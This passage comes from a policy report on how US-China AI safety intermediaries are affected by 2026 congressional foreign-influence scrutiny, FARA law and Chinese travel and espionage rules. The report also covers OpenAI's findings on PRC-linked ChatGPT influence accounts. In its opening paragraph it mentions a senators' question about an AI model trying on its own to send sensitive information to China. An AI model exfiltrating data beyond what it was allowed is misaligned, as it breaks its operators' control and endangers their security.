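In the letters, the senators asked nine questions, with answers due by 26 May. They asked how many Chinese nationals each company employed, how many of them had access to the weights, and which jobs, if any, the company closed to Chinese nationals. They also asked whether the company would tell the government about a theft, or about an AI model that tried to send sensitive information to China by itself.

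The senators had reason to worry, because earlier that year a jury had convicted a Chinese former Google employee of stealing the company's AI secrets. But they did not mention safety dialogues in their letters, and a briefing on Chinese safety standards need not give a visitor access to model weights. A company can limit access by job, vet everyone in sensitive jobs and still let its staff attend such a briefing.

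The harm to intermediaries is likely to be indirect. Chinese employees of American AI companies are unusually well placed to explain each country's work to the other, because they know the language and the technology. Once Congress has asked their employer to count them, some may decide that meeting visitors from Beijing is not worth the trouble, even if the meeting is lawful and the company approves. The senators also warned in their letter that Beijing pressures and intimidates Chinese citizens who work on advanced AI abroad, so the employees who could help intermediaries most may have reason to fear both governments.

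## The April 2026 Senate panel and the charge of Chinese influence

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont held a discussion at the US Capitol on 29 April 2026 about whether AI could destroy humanity. Two of his four guests were Chinese. On the same day, Grassley and Banks wrote to nine technology companies about Chinese espionage. Six weeks later, another senator cited Sanders's event when he asked the Justice Department to investigate a foreign campaign against American AI.

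The panel lasted about 75 minutes, and anyone could watch it live online, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). The speakers were Max Tegmark of MIT, AI researcher David Krueger of the University of Montreal, and Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, who had both signed IDAIS statements and joined by video from China. Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse* reported that the audience in the room was mostly congressional staff and progressive activists.

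### What Xue and Zeng argued

Zeng was the more alarmed of the two. According to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, he told Sanders that nobody had a practical way to prevent a catastrophe caused by superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at every task. He, Xue and Tegmark had backed a statement against building it. Zeng doubted that anyone could prove an AI system completely safe, and wanted developers to make systems as safe as possible before going further. His institute had listed 94 kinds of AI threat and found a similar human behaviour for each. He also saw no reason to let AI make decisions about nuclear weapons.

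Xue spoke mostly about governments. He said international efforts on AI were fragmented because nobody can foresee all the risks, technology changes faster than rules, and rivalry keeps the leading countries apart. He said China issues incomplete rules quickly and updates them later, and admitted that this approach still had weaknesses. He called the idea of an AI race between the United States and China an "inaccurate narrative" because a newcomer from elsewhere could overtake both. He wanted the two countries to find "safe zones" for cooperation, such as safety standards, and to help poorer countries gain access to AI.

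Zeng's warnings added little to the IDAIS statements. Xue's account of Chinese regulation was more useful because listeners could check it against the published rules, but it was selective. When Sanders asked about protecting children, Xue mentioned new rules to keep online information accurate, but not that Chinese regulators also censor political speech. His denial that the two countries were in an AI race also suited Beijing, since Americans who believed it would have less reason to hold China back.

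Neither man mentioned data centres or American restrictions on chip sales, the two subjects on which critics later accused them of helping Beijing.

### The roles behind the academic titles

In his opening remarks, Sanders introduced Xue as a scholar from Tsinghua and Zeng as a scholar from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which Zeng leads as dean. Both also advise the Chinese state. Xue chairs an expert committee on AI governance under the science ministry and is a counsellor of the State Council. Zeng has worked with Xue on the committee.

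These posts give both men a reason to avoid contradicting official policy, and a listener should know about them, though they do not show that anyone told the men what to say. The posts were public, and Broadband Breakfast mentioned Xue's committee in its report that evening, but a viewer who heard only the introductions would have had to look them up. Sanders could have prevented a fair complaint by adding a sentence about them.

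### The objections and Sanders's reply

Before the event, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Sanders of "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI" and wrote that the real danger was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard".

Michael Sobolik, a China specialist at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, was more measured. He told Fox News (2026) that he respected Sanders's concerns about AI, though he thought them overstated, but that Americans should not "partner with foreign adversaries like the Chinese Communist Party" in discussing them. Representative Pat Harrigan pointed out that China had just blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI startup, and objected to giving Chinese experts a say on American technology in return.

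The Washington Post's editorial board called Sanders's idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy. According to Pekingnology, the editorial said Xue and Zeng argued for involving the United Nations in creating guardrails. In the transcript, Xue listed UN bodies among the efforts that had not been effective enough so far.

Sanders answered his critics the same day. He told reporters that if President Trump could sit down with President Xi, leading American and Chinese scientists could do the same, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). He added that competition did not rule out cooperation on AI safety.

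The comparison is imperfect because Trump meets Xi with intelligence briefings and a staff who know what China wants, while the audience at the Capitol had only what the speakers chose to tell them. But a panel cannot make agreements, so an overly trusting senator does less damage there than an overly trusting president does in talks with Xi. Bessent himself proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials that September. That is consistent with his objection if he thinks only the government should deal with China on AI, but it is hard to reconcile with Sobolik's view that adversaries have no place in the discussion.

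### The Bitcoin Policy Institute's report

On 18 May the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a Washington think tank that promotes the cryptocurrency, turned the complaint about the guest list into a charge of organised influence. The Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026) describes the panel as "the culmination of an influence campaign". Its author, Sam Lyman, identifies three sources of foreign influence:

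- Chinese and Russian state media, which have run stories about American data centres pushing up electricity bills.
- American nonprofits funded by Neville Roy Singham, a US businessman living in Shanghai. They have spent years opposing US export controls and, more recently, data centres.
- Foundations of foreign billionaires, mainly the Swiss Hansjörg Wyss and the British Alan Parker, which fund American campaign groups.

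Sanders is part of this account because he had introduced a bill to halt construction of new data centres a month before the panel. More than 230 groups had demanded a halt in a letter in December 2025, and some of those groups receive money from the foreign foundations.

Parts of the report are well supported. Chinese state media publish under their own names, so anyone can read the stories. Lyman also notes that China subsidises up to half the energy costs of its own AI data centres while its English-language outlets criticise American ones. This is good evidence of what Beijing would like Americans to think, but it doesn't show that Beijing caused them to think it, because residents can worry about their electricity bills without prompting from Chinese media. Samm Sacks, who studies US-China technology relations, told Semafor that Chinese state media were probably taking advantage of arguments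 Americans were already making, according to Domino Theory.

The report's evidence about the panel is much weaker, consisting mainly of articles Zeng wrote for Chinese state newspapers and interviews both men gave to state television. Chinese experts who advise their government often appear in such outlets. The report does not show that anyone in Beijing arranged Sanders's invitation or scripted the answers.

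Lyman also makes a claim that the transcript contradicts. In February 2025 Xue told the state broadcaster CGTN that American chip restrictions had been counterproductive. Lyman writes that Xue took "the same position" at the Senate panel two months later. The panel took place 14 months after the CGTN remarks, and Xue did not discuss chip restrictions there.

Near the end, he concedes that whether the three sources of influence coordinate is a question for investigators. This undermines his description of the panel as the culmination of a campaign, because a campaign needs someone to run it. His remaining claim is that several groups with different motives want fewer American data centres. Two of the panel's four speakers were Chinese government advisers, but neither mentioned data centres.

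Lyman and his employer have interests in this debate. The Institute says it has spent two years arguing for American leadership in computing infrastructure. Lyman used to be a senior adviser and chief speechwriter to Bessent, who had attacked the panel three weeks earlier, and before that he directed public policy at Riot Platforms, a digital assets and AI infrastructure company. He disclosed both jobs in his biography below the report. These interests are a reason to check his inferences carefully, as one would check Concordia's claims about Chinese safety, but they don't make the state media stories he collected any less real.

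Some people who worry about China also thought the argument was unwise. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, wrote that telling hundreds of millions of sceptical Americans that the Communist Party had paid for their opinions was "not a winning political message".

### From the report to Congress

Tom Cotton (2026), chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, repeated the Institute's findings in a 10 June letter to the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche. He cited the panel, called two of its members "Chinese government affiliates" and described Tsinghua as a crown jewel of China's effort to combine civilian and military research. He asked for a full investigation and complained that nobody in the network had faced charges under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), which requires people who do certain political work for a foreign principal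 to register.

One accusation became stronger as it was repeated. Lyman first writes that Delhi police, in a case against an Indian news site that Singham had funded, accused the Chinese government of being the network's "ultimate paymaster". In his conclusion, he describes the payments as "judicially identified", although the accusation came from a police charge sheet, not a court. Cotton then told Blanche that various investigations had found that China was the ultimate paymaster.

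Representative Lance Gooden and five colleagues wrote to Blanche on 21 July. In the letter, which the Office of Representative Gooden (2026) published, they did not mention the panel. They asked the department to examine four things:

1. whether advocates on AI were properly disclosing money from sources connected to hostile governments
2. whether groups lobbying or campaigning on AI infrastructure or export controls should register under FARA
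3. whether nonprofits were hiding foreign influence on technology policy
4. whether government agencies needed to coordinate better

The Institute's report and the two letters do not mention Concordia, IDAIS, the Safe AI Forum, the Shaikh Group, the Brookings dialogue or any other AI safety intermediary. Fox News came closest in its article before the panel, which noted that Xue had helped to establish a national AI safety body, apparently CnAISDA. The critics' main targets were opponents of data centres, and most intermediaries have no position on where to build data centres.

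Intermediaries still have reason to worry. Cotton treated a scientist's state advisory post and job at Tsinghua as enough to make a public discussion suspicious. By that standard, most of the meetings Xue takes part in would be suspicious too. The second item on Gooden's list could also cover an American nonprofit that had Chinese partners and published a view on chip controls. That gives scientists another reason to leave chip controls out of joint statements.

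### What OpenAI found

On the day Cotton wrote his letter, OpenAI published evidence of real covert activity. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that the company had banned. Both groups wrote their prompts in simplified Chinese and used software to hide their location, because OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China.

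OpenAI believes that the first group worked in the social media team of a private Chinese technology company that has provincial governments as clients. They posed as Americans and asked ChatGPT for short comments, comic strips and edited pictures blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. Accounts on X posted the results with links to genuine news stories about power prices. The group also tried to generate insults against Chinese dissidents abroad. In work reports that they asked ChatGPT to edit, they discussed how to build believable Facebook accounts and keep Facebook from noticing that they were coordinated.

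The second group's vocabulary suggested a link to China's police and public security system, but OpenAI could not establish who employed them. They produced cartoons and comments accusing the United States of using tariffs to dominate technology, and told ChatGPT to show Trump in the cartoons but not Xi. Related accounts on X spread a false story that OpenAI had lost its users' data.

Most of the operation's posts received little or no visible engagement. OpenAI put the operation in the lowest category of a scale that measures how far such campaigns spread, because it stayed on one platform and showed no sign of reaching a wider public. In its announcement, the company stressed that the operation mattered for what it revealed about the operators' aims, not because it had changed public opinion.

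OpenAI has an interest in discrediting opposition to data centres because it needs them. Domino Theory cites a Wired report that a nonprofit linked to executives at OpenAI and Palantir pays influencers to promote AI and spread fear of China. Outsiders also cannot inspect the banned accounts' prompts. But OpenAI's finding that the posts had negligible reach is more believable, because a company that wanted to blame China for its critics would have preferred to report a large audience. The Institute's own report cites polls in which Virginians' support for new data centres fell from 69% in 2023 to 35% in April 2026, and covert posts that almost nobody read did not cause a fall of that size.

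### A hidden campaign and a public panel

Gooden and his colleagues cited OpenAI's findings and the Institute's report together, but the two concern different conduct, and neither confirms the other. The account operators pretended to be American workers, students and mothers, so their readers did not know to discount what they read. Xue and Zeng gave their real names and employers, answered questions in public and left a recording that critics could study.

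American prosecutors have pursued undisclosed Chinese influence. According to Mondaq, a man named Wang ran the site U.S. News Center, which claimed to serve local Chinese Americans but did not tell them that its content came from China. Wang pleaded guilty in 2026. If the site had labelled the articles as coming from China, readers could have taken the source into account, as they can with China Daily.

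A speaker at a public event can still say false things or lack independence, and a government can use a public event as readily as a private one. Beijing may well have been pleased to see Xue on the panel. But saying that Xue's appearance was useful to Beijing is different from saying that Beijing covertly controlled it, and listeners can test the charge of usefulness by checking whether what Xue said was accurate. Nobody has shown that Chinese intelligence was behind Sanders's panel, whereas Joske alleges that it was behind the China Reform Forum.

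### What makes someone a foreign agent

Cotton and Gooden both relied on FARA, which is broadly worded. Its text, in the Department of Justice's *FARA Index and Act*, raises four questions.

1. Is there a foreign principal? The term covers foreign governments and parties, but also private people, companies, universities and nonprofits based abroad. Concordia and Tsinghua both qualify, as would a British charity.
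2. Does someone act for that principal, as its employee or representative, or at its "order, request, or under the direction or control"?
3. Does that person do certain kinds of work inside the United States? These include trying to influence American policy or public opinion about it, representing the principal before officials, handling its money, and informing Americans about another country's policies.
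4. Does an exemption apply?

A person who answers yes to the first three questions and no to the fourth must register within ten days. Registration makes the work lawful, but the agent must disclose agreements, payments and activities, and update the filing every six months. A wilful violation can be punished with five years in prison.

The word "request" causes the most difficulty, because people ask each other for things all the time. In the Department of Justice's *The Scope of Agency Under FARA*, guidance from 2020, the department adopts a court's view that a request must fall "somewhere between a command and a plea". Being persuaded by a foreign government does not make someone its agent, nor does agreeing with it. The department asks whether it is fair to conclude that the person is "not acting independently", and looks at six factors:

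- whether the principal approached particular people or made a general appeal
- how specific the requested action was
- whether there was payment or pressure
- whether the action served the person's own interests
- whether it matched the person's own opinions
- how close and lasting the relationship was

One of its examples is Billy Carter, President Jimmy Carter's brother. He may sincerely have wanted better relations with Libya, but after he accepted at least $200,000 from its government, the department no longer regarded his lobbying as independent. *FARA A Guide for the Perplexed* (2026), a handbook by the law firm Covington, confirms that a contract or payment is strong evidence of agency but that someone can be an agent without either.

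The exemptions include those for diplomats, private trade, lawyers in court and work that does not mainly serve a foreign interest. Lobbyists who register under a separate domestic law are also exempt, but the department does not accept this when a foreign government is the main beneficiary. The exemption for academic and scientific work, which seems to fit AI safety researchers, protects only people engaged in nothing else. In 2023 the department advised that anyone who engages in any political activity loses it.

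### Three invented cases

Suppose an American nonprofit works with a Beijing institute that the Chinese government funds. In the first case, the nonprofit hosts a dialogue in California. In the second, it sends the institute's proposal to Congress at the institute's request. In the third, it takes the institute's money to lobby.

| | Hosting a dialogue | Passing on a proposal | Paid lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|
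| Who decided on the action | The nonprofit | The institute | The institute |
| Chinese payment | None | None | $200,000 |
| Aimed at US policy | Only indirectly | Yes | Yes |
| Need to register | Very unlikely | Uncertain | Yes |

In the first case, the nonprofit chooses the guests and topics, an American foundation pays, and the institute's scientists accept an invitation. The nonprofit is not acting at anyone's request, so it is not an agent, even if the participants sign a statement that the Chinese government likes. It could be an agent if the institute paid half the costs, chose the speakers and asked it to invite particular congressional staff.

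The second case is the one that should worry intermediaries, because their job is to carry ideas between the two sides. The institute emails the nonprofit a proposal for an AI accident hotline and asks it to give copies to four named senators' offices before a hearing. This suggests agency, because the institute has asked a particular organisation it knows well for a specific act meant to influence American policy. But the nonprofit receives nothing, has wanted a hotline for years and is free to refuse. A hotline would also benefit Americans, so the exemption for work that does not mainly serve a foreign interest might apply.

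The nonprofit could reduce the risk by writing its own assessment of the proposal, including its faults, and deciding for itself who should read it. It could also ask the department for an advisory opinion before acting, as long as its plan was not hypothetical.

In the third case, the institute pays the nonprofit to persuade senators to relax chip controls. The nonprofit must register even if it already opposed the controls, as Billy Carter's case shows. Once registered, it can lobby legally, though few people in Washington would then treat it as neutral.

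Prosecutors have charged a policy expert over conduct that falls between the second and third cases. In 2024 they accused Sue Mi Terry, a former US official, of giving intelligence officers from South Korea, an American ally, access, information and advocacy for more than a decade in return for luxury handbags, expensive meals and money for a think tank programme, according to Mayer Brown (2024). The Justice Department has since deferred the prosecution, FARA.us reports, but the charges alone would make many think tank scholars more careful about favours from foreign officials.

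By these tests, Sanders's panel gives little reason to suspect a FARA violation. Sanders invited the Chinese speakers, and the Institute offers no evidence that anyone in China asked him, Tegmark or Krueger to do anything. The law covers work done within the United States, so it probably does not apply to Xue and Zeng, who spoke by video from China.

The visit that Concordia's staff made that autumn is a harder case. They work for a foreign organisation and came to the United States to inform Americans about Chinese AI policy. Read literally, the law could cover them even if the Chinese government was not involved. They would have to rely on an exemption, and might not qualify if discussing whether both countries should slow AI development counted as political. The department has reason not to read the law so literally, because the same reading would cover a visiting French economist who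 explained European tax policy to an American company.

### A complaint with no Chinese principal

Senator Ted Cruz had already tried, in November 2024, to use FARA against the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British AI safety organisation where Brian Tse once worked. GovAI was about to host a conference in San Francisco with the UK's AI Safety Institute. In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Cruz told the attorney general, Merrick Garland, that GovAI ought to register as a foreign agent. He cited its comments on proposed federal policies, its appearance at a Senate forum and its staff's meetings with policymakers in Washington.

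These were political activities under FARA's broad definition. Cruz also anticipated that GovAI might claim the academic exemption, and argued that its policy work disqualified it. But his letter did not show that GovAI was anyone's agent. He correctly called GovAI, which is based in Britain, a foreign principal, but then asked for GovAI itself to register, without identifying anyone who had ordered or requested its work. Research collaborations with a British government body and a jointly hosted event show a relationship, but the department's guidance requires some sign that the government could direct what GovAI did. Cruz would have had a better argument if he had said that GovAI's employees were its agents, and the same literal reading of FARA would cover Concordia's visitors.

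GovAI called itself "a strictly independent organisation" and promised to cooperate with the authorities if required, Coulter reported for Reuters.

Cruz objected mainly to European-style regulation. His press release, *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), accuses Europeans of trying to hamstring American AI. China appears in the letter as the competitor that would benefit. A safety group with no Chinese contacts can therefore face a FARA complaint if a senator dislikes the rules it recommends. Chinese contacts make the accusation easier to believe, but cutting them off would not have protected GovAI.

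### What the Justice Department has done

Cotton complained in June that nobody in Singham's network had faced charges. On 29 June, Nomani (2026) reported for Fox News in *DOJ launches grand jury probe into Marxist mogul Neville Roy Singham's funding* that a Manhattan grand jury was investigating Singham over alleged financial crimes and had issued subpoenas. Crozier (2026), in *China-based Marxist funding activism now under DOJ investigation*, also cited a source who confirmed the investigation. Neither report connects the investigation to Sanders's panel or to AI safety groups, and a grand jury investigation is not a finding of guilt.

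On 16 September the department published a general warning to unregistered foreign agents. *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, quotes a passage about governments that use "undisclosed agents, intermediaries, false affiliations, covert funding" to influence public debate. Here "intermediaries" means hidden go-betweens, not organisers of scientific meetings, but that distinction might not reassure a cautious university lawyer.

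Readers disagreed about the warning's target. Two days before it, Trump had posted that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and that only China was happy about it. Klippenstein (2026), in *Feds Target AI Critics As “Foreign Agents”*, connected the post to the warning and concluded that the government was threatening AI's critics, though he acknowledged that the Justice Department had identified no particular protests. Wisconsin Bail Out the People Movement's *The First Amendment belongs to the people, not to the U.S. government* (2026) read the warning as a threat to people protesting against the war on Iran and the blockade of Cuba. Just Security, which published Aaron and Hickey's podcast episode about the announcement, *What's Behind the Justice Department's FARA Announcement?* (2026), called it unusual.

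The warning also fits poorly with the department's other decisions. In February 2025 the attorney general, Pam Bondi, limited criminal charges under FARA to conduct resembling traditional espionage, according to Jenner & Block's *Bondi DOJ Pivots on Approach to National Security Enforcement*. Saul Ewing's *The Foreign Agents Registration Act* (2026), a review of 2025, reports that enforcement received less emphasis and that a task force on foreign influence was disbanded. Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward with Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the department was planning a rule that would widen some exemptions, mainly ones that companies and law firms use.

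If Bondi's limit still applies, organisers of an open dialogue have little reason to fear prison. A demand that they register is more plausible and could do serious damage. An intermediary that registered would have to name its Chinese partner as the foreign principal behind its political work and describe its activities in a public file. That would end the confidentiality that Track II talks depend on and could endanger the partner in Beijing, where officials are also suspicious of safety talks.

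The Department of Justice's unit for foreign agents treats its investigations as confidential and gives no updates to people who report a suspected agent, according to the department's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The letters from Cotton and Gooden could therefore have led to undisclosed inquiries, and an organisation that neither letter names could also be under investigation.

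## Chinese limits on contact with foreigners

### The refusals of July 2026

On 21 July 2026, when Gooden and his colleagues asked the Justice Department to look for foreign influence on AI policy, a delegation from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission was in China trying to meet the country's technology companies. Congress created the commission in 2000 to advise it on how trade with China affects American security. Before leaving on the commission's first visit since 2019, the delegation had asked to meet Chinese officials, scholars and leaders of industries including AI and robotics, according to the commission's *U.S.-China Commission Departs for Fact-Finding Trip to China* (2026).

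On a fact-finding trip to China, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission met officials, think tanks and some people from industry. But its vice chair, Mike Kuiken, said it could not arrange many of the meetings it wanted, including some with leading technology companies, and called this "itself a data point" (*U.S.-China Commission Returns from Fact-Finding Trip to China*, 2026).

The Commission did not name the companies. A post on the Chinese technology site 快科技, *美国委员会代表团来中国去华为、DeepSeek等考察：结果被拒* (2026), lists Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek and says all of them refused. It cites only unidentified foreign media, so the list is plausible but unconfirmed. It is also unclear who decided to refuse. Analysts told Razdan that the refusals reflected Beijing's increasingly selective approach to AI diplomacy, which suggests officials were involved, but nobody has published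 an instruction to the companies.

The companies also had their own reasons. 观察者网's *时隔7年访华，美反华机构竟抱怨：被中方冷落了* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha, reports the views of two analysts. Denis Simon, who has long studied Chinese technology, said that China regards the Commission as a participant in policy rather than a neutral investigator, and that candid talks would carry risks for little gain. David Zhang of the consultancy Trivium China said that anything a company told the Commission could appear in its annual report and help to justify the next restrictions. In state media, 王 (2026) made a similar point in *The Uninvited Inspectors*, noting that the Commission had called for tighter export controls and more sanctions in 2025.

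These explanations fit the evidence better than a general refusal to meet Americans. *The Decline of China and Taiwan Codels* reports that Senator Steve Daines visited technology companies in Hangzhou and Guangzhou about a month later. Western researchers also spoke at Concordia's forum in Shanghai that July. The companies seem to have objected to what the Commission would do with their answers. An intermediary that writes for American officials could meet the same objection, even if its intentions are friendly.

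Refusing also hurts the companies, because the Commission will now write about them without their help. Few other Americans can provide the missing information. McCallum and Featherston cite an estimate that fewer than 2,000 Americans are studying in China, down from 11,000 in 2019.

### AI safety as a way to contain China

Some in China suspect that AI safety is a pretext for restrictions. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that, before official talks resumed in autumn 2026, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, Yuyuan Tantian, warned that the talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. Thorbecke attributes this fear to Washington's use of "national security" to justify blacklists and export controls. In July, President Xi had called for AI to remain under human control and opposed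 "overstretching the national security concept".

The suspicion is based on the American lead in AI chips. Feith (2026), in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, cited an estimate that Huawei would produce only 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States that year. If both countries stopped where they were, Chinese companies would lose their chance to catch up. A Chinese official could therefore regard a mutual slowdown as an extension of the chip controls, even if the Americans proposing it sincerely feared AI.

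Amodei's essay of September 2026 strengthened this suspicion. He wrote that slowing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation, but also that the United States should slow China's progress. China's foreign ministry responded by condemning fearmongering and "confrontation and vicious competition". The state-run Global Times called his proposals a "Cold War playbook" for AI, ABC News reported. The ministry objected to how Americans were competing with China and talking about the dangers of advanced AI, but its statement, as quoted, did not deny those dangers.

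Whether a slowdown would hold China back depends on its design. A limit on the computing power used to train any single model would probably restrict American developers first, because they have more chips. A freeze on new data centres would preserve the existing gap. Amodei wanted the chip controls to continue during the slowdown, so Chinese officials had good reason to ask what China would gain from the slowdown.

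Some prominent Chinese experts reject the idea that safety is only a pretext. Xue and Zeng backed a statement against building superintelligence, and such a limit would restrain Chinese as well as American laboratories. Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang signed the London IDAIS statement, under which developers might have to delay a dangerous model. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in Beijing that September that the two countries should "go ahead and build up" their dialogue on AI.

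These men are not necessarily endorsing American policy. Xue, for example, has called the chip restrictions counterproductive. Xi has also said that AI needs human control, so their views stay within what he allows. A junior researcher who went further and argued that China should slow down while the chip controls remained would have less protection.

Other parts of the government may not share the view in the foreign ministry's reply. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Sheehan describes the foreign ministry as the leader of China's AI diplomacy abroad, while the industry ministry does much of the technical work that supports the internet regulator's rules. An intermediary might therefore find officials willing to discuss how to test models even while diplomats denounce a slowdown.

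The Beijing Academy's inclusion on the Entity List has made the suspicion harder to rebut. There is no sign that the US government listed it because it took part in the dialogue on red lines. But a Chinese scientist could reasonably conclude that helping Americans with AI safety does not protect an institution from American sanctions.

### Published rules and reported practice

Chinese researchers who meet foreigners have to consider several published laws. They may also face informal controls, which outsiders know about only from journalists' unnamed sources.

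| Measure | Date | How outsiders know of it |
|---|---|---|
| Law on foreign nonprofits | In force January 2017 | Published text |
| Revised counter-espionage law | In force July 2023 | Published text |
| Revised state-secrets law | In force May 2024 | Published text |
| Advice to avoid the United States | Reported February 2025 | Unnamed sources |
| Approval for AI specialists' foreign trips | Reported May 2026 | Unnamed sources |
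| Regulation on leaving and entering China | In force September 2026 | Published text |
| Approval for some relatives' foreign trips | Reported September 2026 | Unnamed sources |

Since 2023, China's counter-espionage law has extended beyond classified documents to other documents and data "related to national security and interests", without defining which ones qualify. Illegally giving such material to any foreign organisation can count as espionage, even if the recipient has no link to an intelligence service. A Chinese researcher with an unpublished test of how well a model attacks power grids could not be sure that it was safe to share it with an American nonprofit.

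China's state-secrets law requires people with access to classified information to get permission to travel abroad. Official bodies must also protect "work secrets", which are unclassified but could cause harm if leaked. These rules matter for Track II talks because the Chinese experts foreigners most want to meet are often government advisers, who may know both kinds of secret.

The newest rule, which concerns travel more directly, lets the commerce ministry and other departments stop a citizen from leaving China if that person has broken technology export rules in a way that "may endanger" industrial or technological security (*Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration*, 2026, Sinocism's English translation). *China's new exit and entry regulation* (Zhou, 2026) notes that this ban has no fixed time limit, whereas the regulation's other exit bans last from six months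 to three years. The authorities must normally explain a ban in writing, but they can keep it from the person concerned if telling them might affect national security.

A Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times reads "may endanger" as permission to act before any harm occurs. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) reports that the Global Times responded to foreign criticism by saying the regulation merely streamlines existing rules. The article also cites a count by the human rights group Safeguard Defenders of about 136,000 court verdicts imposing exit bans in the previous year. That count is not specific to AI or technology, so it is weak evidence of the risk to an AI researcher. The political scientist Chong Ja Ian told AFP, in *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), that only actual cases would show outsiders how China applies its new powers.

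Another article of the regulation makes anyone who writes an invitation letter for a traveller responsible for its accuracy and requires them to help officials check it. If a Chinese institute invites an American to a workshop on testing models and the discussion turns to chip controls, the institute may have to explain why the discussion differed from the invitation.

Reports of informal controls began in February 2025, when the Wall Street Journal wrote that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. According to Taipei Times (2025), officials feared that travellers might reveal secrets, or that Washington might have them arrested and use them as bargaining chips. GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel* describes these as warnings from officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang province, not a formal ban. Asia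 Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US* adds that travellers had to report in detail on their contacts when they returned. All three outlets were summarising the Journal's article, so they do not confirm one another.

Bloomberg's sources said in May 2026 that China had tightened its controls, requiring top AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get official approval to go abroad (Bloomberg Law, *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms*, 2026). Reuters could not immediately verify the story (Ghosh, *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*, 2026). Employers reportedly helped enforce the controls by asking top researchers to hand over their passports (The Next Web, *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*).

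That September, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval to travel, even for short holidays. In a Taiwanese summary, *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*, 吳 (2026) stresses that this was not a complete ban and suggests that the new regulation gave officials a legal basis for going further. But the regulation's clause on technology deals with people who have already broken a rule, and does not establish the advance approval Bloomberg described. Some such controls probably exist, since two news organisations reported them over a year and a half, but their exact reach is uncertain.

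If they are right, the people who know most about how Chinese companies train and test their models are among the least free to discuss it abroad. Policy analysts seem to have more freedom. Concordia's staff toured American cities in the weeks around the date the regulation took effect. Foreigners could rely on published safety tests instead, but Thorbecke notes that Concordia found only five of ten leading Chinese developers had released any results with a model in the past year.

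Under the reported duty to describe foreign contacts, a Chinese visitor may have to tell the authorities about a conversation they would rather keep private. American hosts should therefore assume that anything they say could reach an official, even if they trust the visitor.

### Michael Kovrig's detention

The Chinese officials who reportedly feared arrests abroad were thinking of Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer, whom Canadian police arrested in Vancouver on 1 December 2018. The United States wanted to try her for allegedly misleading a bank about Huawei's business in Iran. Nine days later, Chinese state security officers in Beijing detained Michael Kovrig, a Canadian analyst, and held him until September 2021.

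Kovrig was a diplomat on leave who worked for the International Crisis Group, a nonprofit that studies how to prevent wars. Much of his work resembled an intermediary's, since he talked to officials and scholars in China and explained what he learned to foreign readers. Two days after the detention, the foreign ministry spokesman Lu Kang said that Crisis Group had not registered under China's law on foreign nonprofits, and that its staff would be breaking the law if they worked in the country. Crisis Group had closed its Beijing operation just before that law took effect.

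The main and much more serious accusation came in March 2019, when the authorities alleged that Kovrig had gathered state secrets and intelligence. They said an important source was Michael Spavor, a Canadian who organised trips to North Korea and whom they had detained at the same time. Prosecutors charged Kovrig with spying in June 2020, and a court tried him behind closed doors in March 2021 but announced no verdict. The authorities published no evidence that outsiders could check, and Crisis Group said he had done only open research.

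There is strong evidence of a connection between the two men's detention and Meng's case, although China denied holding them because of her. In June 2020 another foreign ministry spokesman, Zhao Lijian, said that ending her extradition case could open space for resolving theirs. On 24 September 2021, American prosecutors reached an agreement that let Meng fly home, and China released both men within hours.

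This does not show whether Kovrig had learned anything sensitive. Canadian newspapers reported in 2023 that Spavor blamed Kovrig for passing their conversations to the Canadian government, while Kovrig insisted he had dealt with Spavor honestly. Even if the authorities sincerely suspected Kovrig, they could have chosen to detain him because Canada was holding Meng.

People in similar work learned that innocent intentions might not protect them in a dispute between governments. In January 2019 more than 140 scholars and former diplomats wrote to President Xi that the detentions would make them more cautious about visiting China. Lu's comment gave nonprofits another reason to be cautious, because China could detain someone for a different reason and then cite a gap in the nonprofit's paperwork. Spavor's complaint shows that sources need to know, before they speak, who will receive what they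 say.

The case did not end visits by foreign experts. Western scientists attended IDAIS meetings in Beijing in 2024 and Shanghai in 2025, but they had state-backed hosts and some were world-famous. A less famous analyst who travels alone and interviews people privately has less protection. In June 2026 Chinese authorities detained Min Zin, an American political analyst, in Yunnan province. According to AFP, the US government said he was being held improperly, and the Chinese government said it suspected him of breaking Chinese law. AFP's report does not connect him to AI, but his detention will have reminded foreign analysts of Kovrig's.

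### How intermediaries adapt

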